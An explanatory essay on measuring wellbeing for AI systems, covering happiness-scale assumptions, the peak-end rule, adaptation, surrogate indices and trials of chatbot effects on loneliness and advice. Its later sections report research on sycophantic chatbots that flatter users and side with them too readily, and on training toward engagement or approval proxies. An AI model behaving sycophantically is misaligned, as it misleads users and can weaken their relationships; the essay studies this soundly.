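People in the same category also aren't all equally happy. Group B's very happy people might be ecstatic while group A's are only just above the threshold for that category. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, conclude that ranking two groups' average happiness without assuming a particular distribution requires conditions so strong that real data are unlikely ever to meet them.

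The usual solution is to assume that happiness follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, within each group. Bond and Lang show that this works only if the two groups have exactly the same variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Suppose that happiness h in a group has mean μ and variance σ². We can replace h with e^(ch), where c is any positive number, without changing anybody's place in the order. The group's average on the new scale is

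e^(cμ + c²σ²/2),

which depends on the variance as well as the mean. If group A has mean 0.2 and variance 1, and group B has mean 0 and variance 1.5, then A leads on the original scale but B leads on the new one whenever c is greater than 0.8. The new scale stretches out the top, where the more varied group has more people. If the more varied group is the one in the lead, a scale that stretches out the bottom, −e^(−ch), can reverse the ranking instead.

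Bond and Lang name three well-known findings whose direction depends on whether happiness is distributed normally or log-normally (meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed). The findings are that a US programme that helped poor families move to better neighbourhoods made those families happier, that American men have become happier relative to women, and that economic growth doesn't make countries happier.

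The World Economic Forum (2014) published a similar exercise for 57 countries, using the four-point happiness scale in the World Values Survey. If happiness is normally distributed, the five happiest countries are Mexico, Trinidad and Tobago, Great Britain, Ghana and Colombia. If the distribution is instead stretched out at the bottom, they are New Zealand, Sweden, Canada, Norway and Great Britain. A builder who trained a system on such averages could draw opposite lessons about whether economic development makes people happy, depending on which distribution they assumed.

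Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik accept that relabelling can reverse results, but ask when it can and how strange the new labels would have to be. They derive a simple test in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research*. In the invented example, the test compares the share of each group above each cut-off between categories. Group A has more people above "not too happy" (90% against 80%), but fewer who are "very happy" (25% against 30%). Because neither group leads at both cut-offs, some numbering can reverse which group has the higher average. If A had led at both, no numbering could have.

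In the same comparison, A's share in the bottom category is 10 percentage points lower than B's, and B's share in the top category is 5 points higher than A's. B therefore comes out ahead only if the step from middle to top is worth more than twice the step from bottom to middle. Kaiser and Vendrik find that reversals generally require people to use the scale in a strongly non-linear way, and they argue from economic and psychological evidence that people use it approximately linearly. When no relabelling can reverse a result, Bond and Lang's other method is to assume how wellbeing is distributed within each category, which Kaiser and Vendrik regard as speculative.

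Researchers can partly test whether people use scales linearly. Oswald (2008) had people rate their own height on a subjective scale and found that the ratings had a close to linear relation with their measured height. This is reassuring about how people use scales in general, but people can't see others' satisfaction as they can see others' height.

In 2022, Kaiser and Oswald used about 700,000 observations from surveys that had followed people in Britain, Germany and Australia to test whether lower reported satisfaction predicted that people would later leave their home, job or partner, or go to hospital. It did, and the relation was fairly close to linear. A single number for feelings also predicted these outcomes better than a combined set of economic and social variables. This is good evidence that the numbers contain real information. It's weaker evidence that the points on the scale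 are evenly spaced, because a linear relation shows this only if the chance of leaving also rises linearly with how bad people feel. People might put up with moderate unhappiness for years and leave only when it becomes severe.

In 2025 Kaiser and Anthony Lepinteur asked of published research more broadly how far scale use would have to depart from a straight line before results changed. This question is more useful to a builder than whether a reversal is possible at all. A builder could recompute the scores under several plausible shapes for the scale and let the system act on a ranking only if it holds under all of them. Large differences would usually pass this test. The student's choice would fail it if the plausible shapes included steps 30% smaller near the top. Reversing the two groups would take a much more extreme, twofold difference.

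A wellbeing function also needs the relative sizes of effects, not just their signs. If an action would reduce loneliness but increase unemployment, knowing that both are bad isn't enough to evaluate it. Kaiser and Vendrik derive limits on how far relabelling can change the ratio between two effects. If those limits are wide, the data can't settle the trade-off, even when no relabelling could turn either effect from bad to good.

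### Comparing one person's 6 with another's

Even if everyone spaced their answers evenly, two people could use the same numbers differently. One might reserve 10 for bliss while another gives it to any life without serious complaints. A simple model is

r = a + b·w,

where w is the person's wellbeing on a common scale, r is the number they report, a shifts all their answers up or down, and b stretches or compresses them.

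A shift is often harmless, because it cancels out when we subtract a person's score before an action from their score afterwards. A stretch remains after the subtraction, so it can make a harmful action look beneficial. Suppose an action raises Ann's reported score by 2 and lowers Ben's by 1, for an apparent net gain of 1. If Ann uses the common scale but Ben's reported score changes by only 0.4 for each point on that scale (b = 0.4), his real loss is 2.5 and the action does more harm than good. A shift can also cause errors under rules that give extra weight to the worse off, because applying those rules requires knowing who is worse off.

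In 2023 Daniel Benjamin and colleagues reported a way to measure these differences. They gave about 3,350 people recruited online a set of calibration questions, designed to have the same objective answer for everybody. A question might show all respondents the same image, or describe the same imaginary person, and ask for a rating. If the ratings differ, the researchers attribute the difference to how people use the scale. They found substantial differences, which were correlated with demographic characteristics. So the problem doesn't average out when we compare groups, because one group may tend to use higher numbers than another.

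The correction estimates how each person uses the scale and adjusts their answers to remove the difference. Suppose, as an invented example, that the common ratings for two calibration questions are 3 and 7, but one respondent answers 4 and 6. If this person's answers equal a + b × the common rating, then b = 0.5 and a = 2.5, which means they squeeze their answers towards the middle. If they report a life satisfaction of 7, the corrected figure is (7 − 2.5) ÷ 0.5 = 9. Benjamin and colleagues applied their adjustments to several standard analyses of wellbeing, and some of the results changed.

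The correction assumes that people rate their own lives the same way they rate the calibration questions, but someone might be cautious about rating a stranger's life and generous about their own. Respondents must also understand the questions the same way, which is easier to ensure for a simple image than for a description of a marriage. Still, an AI system could easily ask a new user a few calibration questions, and the answers would help it interpret that user's rating of 7.

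Some economists have doubted that anyone can compare one person's satisfaction with another's, and Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that nobody could. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* describes how economists came to associate utility with preferences and effectively gave up measuring feelings, until interest began to return in the 1970s. The institute defends the use of subjective scales and argues that there are good reasons to reject the assumptions behind Bond and Lang's reversals.

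People might use a scale in similar ways without agreeing to, because those who answer a survey usually want to be understood. The easiest way to be understood is to treat the numbers as evenly spaced and the ends as the limits that other people would have in mind. But this explains only rough agreement, and it might fail between groups with very different lives. In a 2016 draft, Bond and Lang tested two assumptions together: that happiness is normally distributed among disabled and non-disabled people, and that both groups report it in the same way. The data ruled out both being true. Either assumption could be the false one, so this doesn't prove that disabled people use the scale differently, but a builder shouldn't assume that they use it in the same way.

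Refusing to compare people's wellbeing would be a mistake, because many decisions involve a comparison even when no number is attached. An assistant makes one when it helps one family member at another's expense, and a government makes one when it funds one clinic and not another. The Treasury uses the same WELLBY price for everyone regardless of income, on grounds of equity. This is partly a moral decision to count people equally, and it would remain reasonable even if their scales differed somewhat. But people who use only a narrow part of the scale would still get less weight, because their gains and losses would look smaller than they are.

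### Where zero lies

The 0–10 question doesn't define a neutral level. Its 0 means "not at all" satisfied with life, which may well be worse than neutral, and its 5 isn't labelled as the point where good and bad balance. Net affect from the day reconstruction method looks more promising because it is zero when positive and negative ratings are equal. But that balance depends on which emotions the researchers list. If they replace a mild negative emotion with one that people feel more often, people's net affect falls even though their days were no worse.

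One way to locate the neutral level is to ask people at what level of life satisfaction they would be indifferent between living and not living. Tessa Peasgood and colleagues asked UK respondents this in 2018 and found a neutral level of about 2 on the life-satisfaction scale. The sample was small, and respondents found it hard to imagine life at the lower end of the scale.

HM Treasury thinks a neutral level of 2 may be too high, because many more people report a life satisfaction of 2 or below than take their own lives. As evidence the other way, it notes that people who describe their health as very bad still report an average life satisfaction of about 5. It settles on 1, but acknowledges that the data are limited.

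The comparison with suicide is weak evidence about the neutral level for a single year. People whose lives are bad for them may go on living because they hope for better, fear death, have religious objections or don't want to hurt their families. Most of these reasons have little to do with how good the present year is. The survey question doesn't isolate the neutral level either, since someone who says they would rather live at 2 may be thinking of their children or of the years to come.

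Setting the neutral level at 2 instead of 1 raises the price of a WELLBY. A year in full health is then worth six points instead of seven, so the Treasury's lower estimate rises from £10,023 to £11,693. If the neutral level were 5, a year in full health would be worth only three points and the same method would give £23,386, well above the Treasury's upper estimate.

The choice of neutral level also affects whose lives seem worth extending. Suppose an AI system helps allocate a medical budget, and a treatment would give a patient one more year at a life satisfaction of 4. That year is worth 3 points if the neutral level is 1, and 2 points if it is 2. If the neutral level is 5, the year is worth −1 point, and the system would count the treatment as a harm even if the patient badly wanted it.

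## Adding up wellbeing over a life

In the medical example, the patient's extra year was scored separately, and that score was added to the score for the rest of the patient's life. Adding up scores for moments or years is the natural way to score a whole life, but it gives the right answer only under certain conditions, and some philosophers think it is wrong in principle.

### The area under the curve

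In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that continuously recorded how much pleasure a person was feeling. The person's happiness between two dates would be the area between the recorded curve and the zero line. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, worked out when this is the right calculation. They start from "instant utility", which is how good or bad an experience feels at the time. The total for an episode is

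U = ∫ u(t) dt,

where u(t) is instant utility at time t and the integral runs over the length of the episode. Two hours at a steady +3 are worth 6 units. If half an hour at −4 follows, the total falls to 4.

They prove that a ranking of episodes comes from an integral of this general kind if and only if it meets three conditions, plus some technical ones:

1. Adding a neutral stretch, which feels neither good nor bad, changes nothing.
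2. Making a moment feel better never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one stretch with another that has a higher total improves the whole, whatever comes before or after.

The third condition is the crucial one because it makes the value of a stretch independent of what came before. The theory applies this condition to feelings, not activities. A strenuous afternoon walk may be less pleasant after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a computer, but that difference already shows up in how the walk feels. The condition only rules out any further effect of the morning on the walk's value.

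A wellbeing function that relied on the integral would therefore have to forecast how a walk would feel to a particular person, given how their morning went, rather than add a fixed score for "a walk" each time someone took one. *Back to Kahneman* (2024) argues that it may be hard to find stretches of life that are independent of one another and whose measurements capture everything relevant about each moment.

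The formula also depends on how instant utility is measured. If the scale has a true zero but otherwise only ranks moments, the theorem gives ∫ v(u(t)) dt, where v is a function that never decreases and equals zero at zero. The builder still has to find v, which determines how much an hour at 8 is worth compared with an hour at 4. The simpler formula requires a scale on which differences in utility are comparable. Both formulas assume that a person uses the scale in the same way throughout life, which Kahneman and colleagues concede is unlikely if we compare a baby's experiences with an adult's.

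*Happiness* estimates that a life contains about half a billion waking moments, so a wellbeing function has to summarise them. If lifetime wellbeing is the integral of momentary wellbeing over time, the order of the moments doesn't affect the total, and we only need to know how long the person spends at each level. On a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10, this reduces half a billion scores to eleven durations, which a researcher could estimate by experience sampling.

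### What memory leaves out

People also summarise their experiences when they remember them, but not by integrating. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 male students held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in water at the same temperature for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the experimenters gradually warmed the water to about 15°C. This was still unpleasant, but most students found it less painful. Some students did the short trial first and others the long one.

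The students then chose which trial to repeat. The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more, yet 22 of the 32 chose it. In a replication without pain ratings during the trials, 24 of 37 chose the long trial.

Students' choices depended on how the long trial ended. For 21 students, pain fell by at least two points on a 0–14 scale during the last 30 seconds, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4, and 17 of them chose the long trial. Only 5 of the other 11 did. This fits the peak-end rule, under which people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last. If pain peaked at 8.5, that average is 8.5 for the short trial and about 6.5 for the long one. An episode's length hardly counts, a pattern called duration neglect. Just over half the students correctly said the long trial had lasted longer, but knowing this had little influence on their choice.

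Hospital patients show a similar pattern. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Patients rated their pain every minute on a scale from 0 to 10. Over the last three minutes, the average was 1.7 in this group and 2.5 in the other. Afterwards, this group rated the total discomfort of the procedure at 4.4, while the other group rated it at 4.9. The correlation between the length of the procedure and this later rating was only 0.10.

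This trial is weaker evidence than the cold-water experiment that people can prefer more pain to less. The modified procedure lasted 27.6 minutes on average, against 26.8 for the standard one, and its average pain was slightly lower, so the two groups probably suffered about the same amount in total. In the following years, 53% of the modified group and 48% of the others returned for another colonoscopy, a difference that chance could explain. The difference became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' histories, the reasons for the procedure and what it had found.

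People's memories are a reasonable guide to how good or bad an episode was on average, but a poor guide to how long it lasted. In the same trial, a patient's average pain predicted the later rating better than either the peak or the final pain did alone. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes and found that the peak and end predicted people's later evaluations about as well as the overall average did, while duration had almost no effect.

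The pattern also depends on what researchers ask. In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) analysed 131,575 reports from 1,889 people in everyday life. Peaks and ends disproportionately influenced how people later judged their wellbeing, but the influence varied with the wording of the question. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) describes a study in three countries where the time-weighted average of people's feelings best predicted how they rated a whole day, and the end of the day hardly mattered. This doesn't contradict duration neglect, because every day is about equally long.

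A function trained on people's ratings of past episodes would learn to neglect duration. It might rate the 90-second trial above the 60-second one, or assign little value to ending a moderate pain after ten years instead of twenty. It could also learn to improve ratings by prolonging bad experiences with a gentler ending. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak-End Rule* (2025) examines the ethics of doing this to patients. There can be good reasons for it. For example, a better memory of a test might bring someone back for a later one that saves their life. But the function should count that as a later benefit and still count the extra minutes of discomfort as a harm.

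It would help to ask better questions, such as Kahneman and colleagues' suggestion to ask people separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average. They also report that people who see two hypothetical pain profiles side by side almost always choose the one with less pain, although most follow the peak-end rule when they judge the profiles one at a time.

### Rising and falling lives

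Even a perfect record of someone's wellbeing at every moment might not be enough to judge their life as a whole. Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* (1991) compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and early struggles, then improves until it ends in success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then declines into disaster and a miserable old age. With invented numbers, the first life might score 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 in successive decades, and the second the same numbers in reverse. Both total 35, but Velleman thinks most people would consider the rising life better.

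According to what Dorsey (2015) calls the shape-of-a-life hypothesis, lives are better when wellbeing rises over time. If it is true, a life's value isn't just the sum of its moments, and the eleven durations leave out something that matters. People do seem to like improvement, since Ariely and Loewenstein cite studies in which people preferred sequences of payments, holidays and painful experiences that got better over time.

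An obvious reply is that whether a life improves or declines already affects how good its moments are. Someone whose life is improving can look forward with hope and back with pride, while someone whose life is declining may feel regret and dread. We may also assume that joys and miseries are more intense in adulthood than in childhood. If so, we haven't really imagined two lives with equal sums. A related reply in Daily Philosophy's *Happy Endings* is that we focus on the part of each life from about our own age onwards, and the second half of the rising life contains more happiness.

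Velleman doubts that people are ignoring the stipulation. He expects they would explain their preference for the rising life by saying that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse, not that old age is more intense. This is weak evidence, because people can be wrong about why they prefer something. On average, the students in the cold-water experiment said the long trial had been less cold at its worst, which was false.

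Velleman's other argument is stronger. If lifetime wellbeing is a sum, a happy childhood guarantees a person a certain amount of it, and an unhappy one permanently lowers the highest total they can reach. Velleman says we don't read the first chapters of a biography this way. A defender of adding could accept this implication and say that fifteen good years are a permanent gain, however badly the rest of the life goes.

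Velleman also denies that the slope itself is what matters. Suppose a politician struggles for years and then either wins an election or wins the lottery and retires. His wellbeing could follow the same curve in both cases, but only the election makes the struggle worthwhile. Similarly, ten unhappy years of marriage might lead to happiness with the same partner or to a divorce and happiness with someone else. Velleman thinks the first life may be better even if the two are equally good day by day, because the later happiness redeems the earlier effort.

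A builder could try to include shape by adding a bonus for improvement:

G = (sum of yearly scores) + k × (last score − first score).

This would give the election and the lottery win the same bonus, so it misses Velleman's point. It is also dangerous if k is greater than 1, because a system could then raise the score by making someone's first year worse. Lowering that year by one point would reduce the sum by 1 but increase the bonus by more than 1.

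If the function gives credit for redeeming past effort, then the more someone has suffered in a marriage, the higher it would score staying. People already find it hard to abandon a failing project after investing a lot in it, and an adviser that added to this pressure could harm them. A safer design would use the sum of wellbeing over a life as the default and tell people when an option would waste or redeem something they had worked for, so that they could decide how much that matters.

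### What fades and what lasts

Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of feelings to return towards their earlier level after a change. Similarly, if you put one hand in warm water and the other in slightly warmer water, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold.

The integral can account for adaptation, which only changes the wellbeing curve, but the effect on the total can be large. An improvement of 2 points that lasts ten years adds 20 to the total. If half of the remaining improvement disappears after each year, it adds 2 + 1 + 0.5 + …, or just under 4, over the same ten years.

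In the best-known study of adaptation, from 1978, Philip Brickman and colleagues asked 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralyzed in accidents and a comparison group of 22 how happy they were. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners averaged 4.0, the accident victims 3.0 and the comparison group 3.8. The winners were hardly happier than the comparison group, and the accident victims were less unhappy than most people would guess, though still well below the others. The study couldn't show how anyone had changed because it measured each person only once.

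Later research followed the same people for years and found that adaptation varies by event. Using a German survey of more than 24,000 people, Richard Lucas and colleagues found that the average boost from marriage soon disappeared. But people's life satisfaction didn't fully recover after unemployment, even when they found new jobs. Lucas also found little adaptation to disability, but Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee estimated from British data that people recover about half of the life satisfaction they lose after a moderate disability and 30% after a severe one. Chronic pain, mental illness and intolerable noise also seem hard to get used to.

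Even the finding about lottery winners now looks doubtful. In 2020 Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini reported on Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Large prizes raised the winners' life satisfaction for more than a decade, with no sign of fading, but had much less effect on their happiness. A function based on life satisfaction would therefore count a large prize as a lasting benefit, while a function based on feelings would count it as a smaller benefit.

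People are bad at predicting how much they will adapt to changes in their lives. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that when we imagine being paralysed, we think of the tragedy of becoming paralysed and judge all the years afterwards by it. A wellbeing function trained on such predictions would overstate the effects of events that people adapt to.

### How many years to count

The student's choice between staying put and taking the course depends on how many years the function adds up. Staying put gives 6 every year. The course gives 4 in the first year and an expected 7.1 in each later year (0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5).

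| Years counted | Stay put | Take the course (expected total) | Advantage of the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| 2 | 12 | 11.1 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 18 | 18.2 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 24 | 25.3 | +1.3 |

A system that looked only two years ahead would advise against the course, and one that looked three or four years ahead would recommend it. The two-year advice also depends on summing wellbeing across years. If the student remembered years the way people remember short episodes, the peak-end rule would give the course an expected score of 7.1 after two years, against 6 for staying put, because the hard first year would not count. A bonus for improvement with k = 0.5 would also favour the course after two years, by 12.65 to 12.

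Adaptation could reverse the four-year result. Suppose a successful course leads to 8 in the second year, but the student gets used to the new life and scores 7 in the third year and 6 in the fourth. The expected total for the course falls to 23.2, below the 24 for staying put. Even if the student also adapts to an unsuccessful course, scoring 5, 5.5 and 6 in the second, third and fourth years, the total is only 23.65. Every path has then reached 6 by the fourth year, so counting more years wouldn't close the gap.

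This suggests that it is better to keep counting until the forecasts for the two options meet than to use a fixed horizon. If the benefits of the course lasted for a forty-year career, a four-year limit would miss most of them. But a longer horizon relies more on forecasts of delayed effects and makes the result more sensitive to any discount on later years.

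## Finding out how an action affects wellbeing later

A longer horizon helps only if the forecasts for later years are reasonably accurate. A system can learn to forecast only from cases with known outcomes, and nobody finds out what happens after most of the advice that AI assistants give.

### Why late outcomes make poor training signals

Suppose a company wants to train an assistant on its users' life satisfaction and asks each user for a rating once a year. A user who gets ten replies a day will receive 3,650 between ratings. If the rating goes up, the company can't tell which replies helped, or whether any did, because the user may have recovered from an illness or started a relationship. Machine-learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem, because it requires working out which of many earlier actions deserve credit for a later result.

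The ratings are also noisy. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 2 points and a new version of the assistant raises life satisfaction by 0.1 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 6,300 people using the new version and another 6,300 using the old one. A large company could manage this, but it would learn only the effect of the whole version, not of any particular reply.

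*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful. Regret, progress towards goals and better relationships show up late and are hard to observe, so developers train on substitutes such as engagement or how helpful a reply seems.

A developer can fill the gap by training a second model to predict the user's later wellbeing from part of a conversation, then rewarding each reply by how much it changes the prediction. Suppose the model predicts a life satisfaction of 5 at the start, 5.5 after the first reply and 5.2 after the second. After a third and final reply, the user later reports a 6. The rewards for the three replies are +0.5, −0.3 and +0.8, which add up to 1, the actual outcome minus the starting prediction. The predictions in between cancel out, so the assistant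 can't raise its total by manipulating them.

This technique, potential-based shaping, makes a sparse signal denser without changing which behaviour is best. Anderson and colleagues point out that it helps with assigning credit but not with deciding which outcome to aim for. Somebody also still has to collect the final 6. If the last prediction is used instead, the reward goes to conversations that the model predicts will end well, whether or not they do.

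### The surrogate index

In 2019 the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed the surrogate index, a way to estimate a long-run effect without waiting for it. They tested it on a job-training programme in California and found that they could have estimated the programme's effect on employment over nine years using people's employment over the first year and a half.

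The method needs two sets of data. One covers people whom researchers have followed for a long time, and records their background characteristics X, several short-run outcomes S and the long-run outcome Y. The other comes from a new experiment, in which only X and S are available so far. The researcher uses the older data to estimate

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

which is the average long-run outcome among people with short-run outcomes s and characteristics x. The researcher then calculates this figure for everyone in the experiment and compares the average for people who received the treatment with the average for those who didn't.

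*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind this. Treatment in the experiment must be as good as random once we account for background characteristics. The comparability assumption requires the relation between short-run and long-run outcomes to be the same in both datasets. The surrogacy assumption requires the whole long-run effect to run through the short-run outcomes, so if we already know someone's S and X, learning whether they received the treatment should not help us predict their Y.

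An invented example shows what happens when surrogacy fails. In the older data, each extra point of mood after a conversation goes with 0.3 points more life satisfaction a year later, and each point of progress towards the user's goals goes with 0.2 more. A new assistant raises mood by 1 point and progress by 0.5, so the index predicts a gain of 0.4 (0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5). But the assistant also replaces some conversations with friends, which lowers users' life satisfaction a year later by 0.7 points without affecting their mood or progress now. The true effect is 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3. Adding time with friends to the index would fix this if that time had already fallen when the researchers measured it.

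The sign can reverse even when everything does run through the short-run outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a case where a change makes loyal customers use a service much more and wavering customers use it slightly less. Average use goes up, but more customers leave. Something similar could happen with wellbeing. Suppose half of an assistant's users are contented and half are isolated:

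| | Change in mood now | Later life satisfaction per point of mood | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented users | +2 | 0.1 | +0.2 |
| Isolated users | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Average | +0.75 | | −0.15 |

An index that used only mood would predict a benefit. If the data recorded who was isolated, the index could treat the two groups separately and get the right answer.

Businesses have checked the method against outcomes they later observed. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports that, after the first month, estimates from the surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. A policy that directly maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat what the company was already doing. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) compares the index with measured long-term outcomes in 200 experiments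 at Netflix and concludes that faster testing is probably worth the loss of reliability. These results are encouraging, but companies record revenue routinely. To run the same check on wellbeing, a company would have to find its users again much later and ask them about it.

### Approval and engagement as stand-ins

Many companies use a simpler method, the "autosurrogate", described in *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice. They take the short-run effect on a metric, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, as their estimate of the long-run effect on the same metric. This works badly when people try a feature because it is new, tire of it, or click on something that disappoints them.

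For chatbots, the most convenient metrics are engagement (how much people use the system) and approval (which replies they like). Developers train on approval directly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare possible replies and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Anderson and colleagues accept that this works well when a person can judge success immediately, such as whether computer code runs. Nobody can immediately judge whether advice about leaving a partner was good.

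Even long-term engagement is an ambiguous sign of wellbeing. A user may stop asking an assistant about a problem because it has been solved, or come back every night because it is getting worse.

A more specific flaw of approval is that people like replies that agree with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts by people who had asked a Reddit forum whether they were in the wrong and been told that they were. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

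They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who talked to a flattering version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who talked to an unflattering one, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the quality of the chatbot's replies 9% higher than the other group did, and their own likelihood of using it again 13% higher, according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title. A developer who chose between the two versions by these ratings would have picked the flattering one.

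The comparison was harsh, though, because the researchers told the unflattering version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to the preprint. Some of the difference between the two versions' results may therefore come from the criticism rather than the flattery. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions straight after the conversation, so we don't know whether anyone apologised or was better off for it. The "dependence" in the title refers to people's stated willingness to return.

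Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared people using a flattering model with people using a neutral one over three weeks. At the end, the flattery group was less satisfied with its real-world social interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. People in the flattery group felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, which seems to explain part of their lower satisfaction.

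This is a problem for anyone building a surrogate index. Between humans, feeling understood tends to precede benefits for people and their relationships. But Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that flattered participants felt better understood by other people or became more intellectually humble. An index built from data on human friendships would count feeling understood as a sign of future benefits, even though the feeling came from a source that doesn't seem to produce them.

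People may choose flattery even when they have alternatives. In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging model without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging model were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Preferences can also change with use. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a 28-day trial in which daily conversations with ChatGPT shifted people's preferences about whom to turn to for support. A system trained on people's preferences could therefore have helped create those preferences.

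### Trials that measured wellbeing

Several randomised trials have measured wellbeing itself. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues tested a single conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). Cachia, Zhao and colleagues tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot talks with students about their mood and suggests exercises such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone (*AI for Proactive Mental Health*, 2026).

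| Trial | People | What they did | Comparison | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 UK adults | Discussed health, work or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes | Discussing hobbies with GPT-4o | 2–3 weeks later |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 people in the US | Talked to a flattering model every other day for three weeks | A neutral model | End of the three weeks |
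| Zhao and colleagues | 625 US ChatGPT users | Gave up AI assistants for 14 days | Giving them up for one day | Two weeks after the 14 days |
| Cachia and colleagues | 486 US students | Had access to Flourish for six weeks | A waiting list | End of the six weeks |

In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 75% of the people who had asked for personal advice said at the follow-up that they had acted on it. The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one wellbeing score. Immediately after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 lower than the group that had chatted about hobbies. At the follow-up it scored 0.02 lower, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04, so any average advantage of advice over chatting about hobbies was probably tiny.

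The same trial shows how easily a system could credit the wrong cause. People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, by 0.11 on the wellbeing score. That difference alone is weak evidence that the advice worked, because in the comparison group, which had only discussed hobbies, people who followed the chatbot's suggestions also improved more than those who didn't, by 0.17. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change their lives may be both more likely to follow advice and more likely to improve anyway.

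Expert opinion is more favourable to AI advice. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and counsellors, to compare replies to 50 Reddit posts about self-discipline. These experts ranked replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human replies, and the gap widened when they considered long-term benefit. But their rankings are forecasts, and nobody checked what happened to the posters. AI advice could also be better than Reddit's and still do no more for someone's wellbeing than a chat about hobbies.

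Zhao and colleagues found that two weeks without AI assistants reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with one day without them. The difference was 0.16 two weeks after people could use the assistants again. People in the two-week group also met others in person more often, although most participants had mainly used ChatGPT for productivity rather than company. Some described asking family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Emotional state and broader psychological wellbeing did not change significantly.

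These estimates have some weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in. Before the final survey, 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the longer group, though Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the dropout and got similar results. They also recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably left out those who depended on it most.

By the sixth week, students with access to Flourish reported more positive emotion than those on the waiting list, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. Their loneliness fell faster, and their scores on a measure of flourishing held steady while the other group's declined slightly. Negative emotion, depression, anxiety and stress didn't differ significantly between the groups. Most of the positive results only just reached statistical significance, and Cachia and colleagues tested many outcomes, so some could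 be due to chance. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third owns shares in it.

Students who used the AI app Flourish became less lonely, and so did ChatGPT users who gave AI up. Both results could be true, because Flourish encourages people to contact one another, while a general assistant can make it unnecessary to ask anyone for help. The app's benefit may also partly reflect the attention students received and their expectation of feeling better, since the comparison group was on a waiting list and got nothing new. Luettgau and colleagues gave both groups a chatbot, which removes most of that advantage. If Cachia and colleagues had compared Flourish with a chatbot that discussed hobbies, the gains might have been smaller.

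The findings are more consistent for general wellbeing, which hardly changed in the trials by Luettgau and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues. A surrogate index based only on people's current mood would have missed the change in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found.

None of these trials lasted long enough to measure the later effects that a wellbeing function has to account for. Two weeks after the abstention ended, people in the group that abstained longer reported feeling more competent and autonomous. That difference hadn't been there on the last day, so a shorter trial would have missed it. People also adapt, so some early gains may fade. If an assistant had advised the student in the earlier example to take the demanding course, a follow-up after three weeks would have covered only the start of the hard first year, and the advice would have looked like a mistake.

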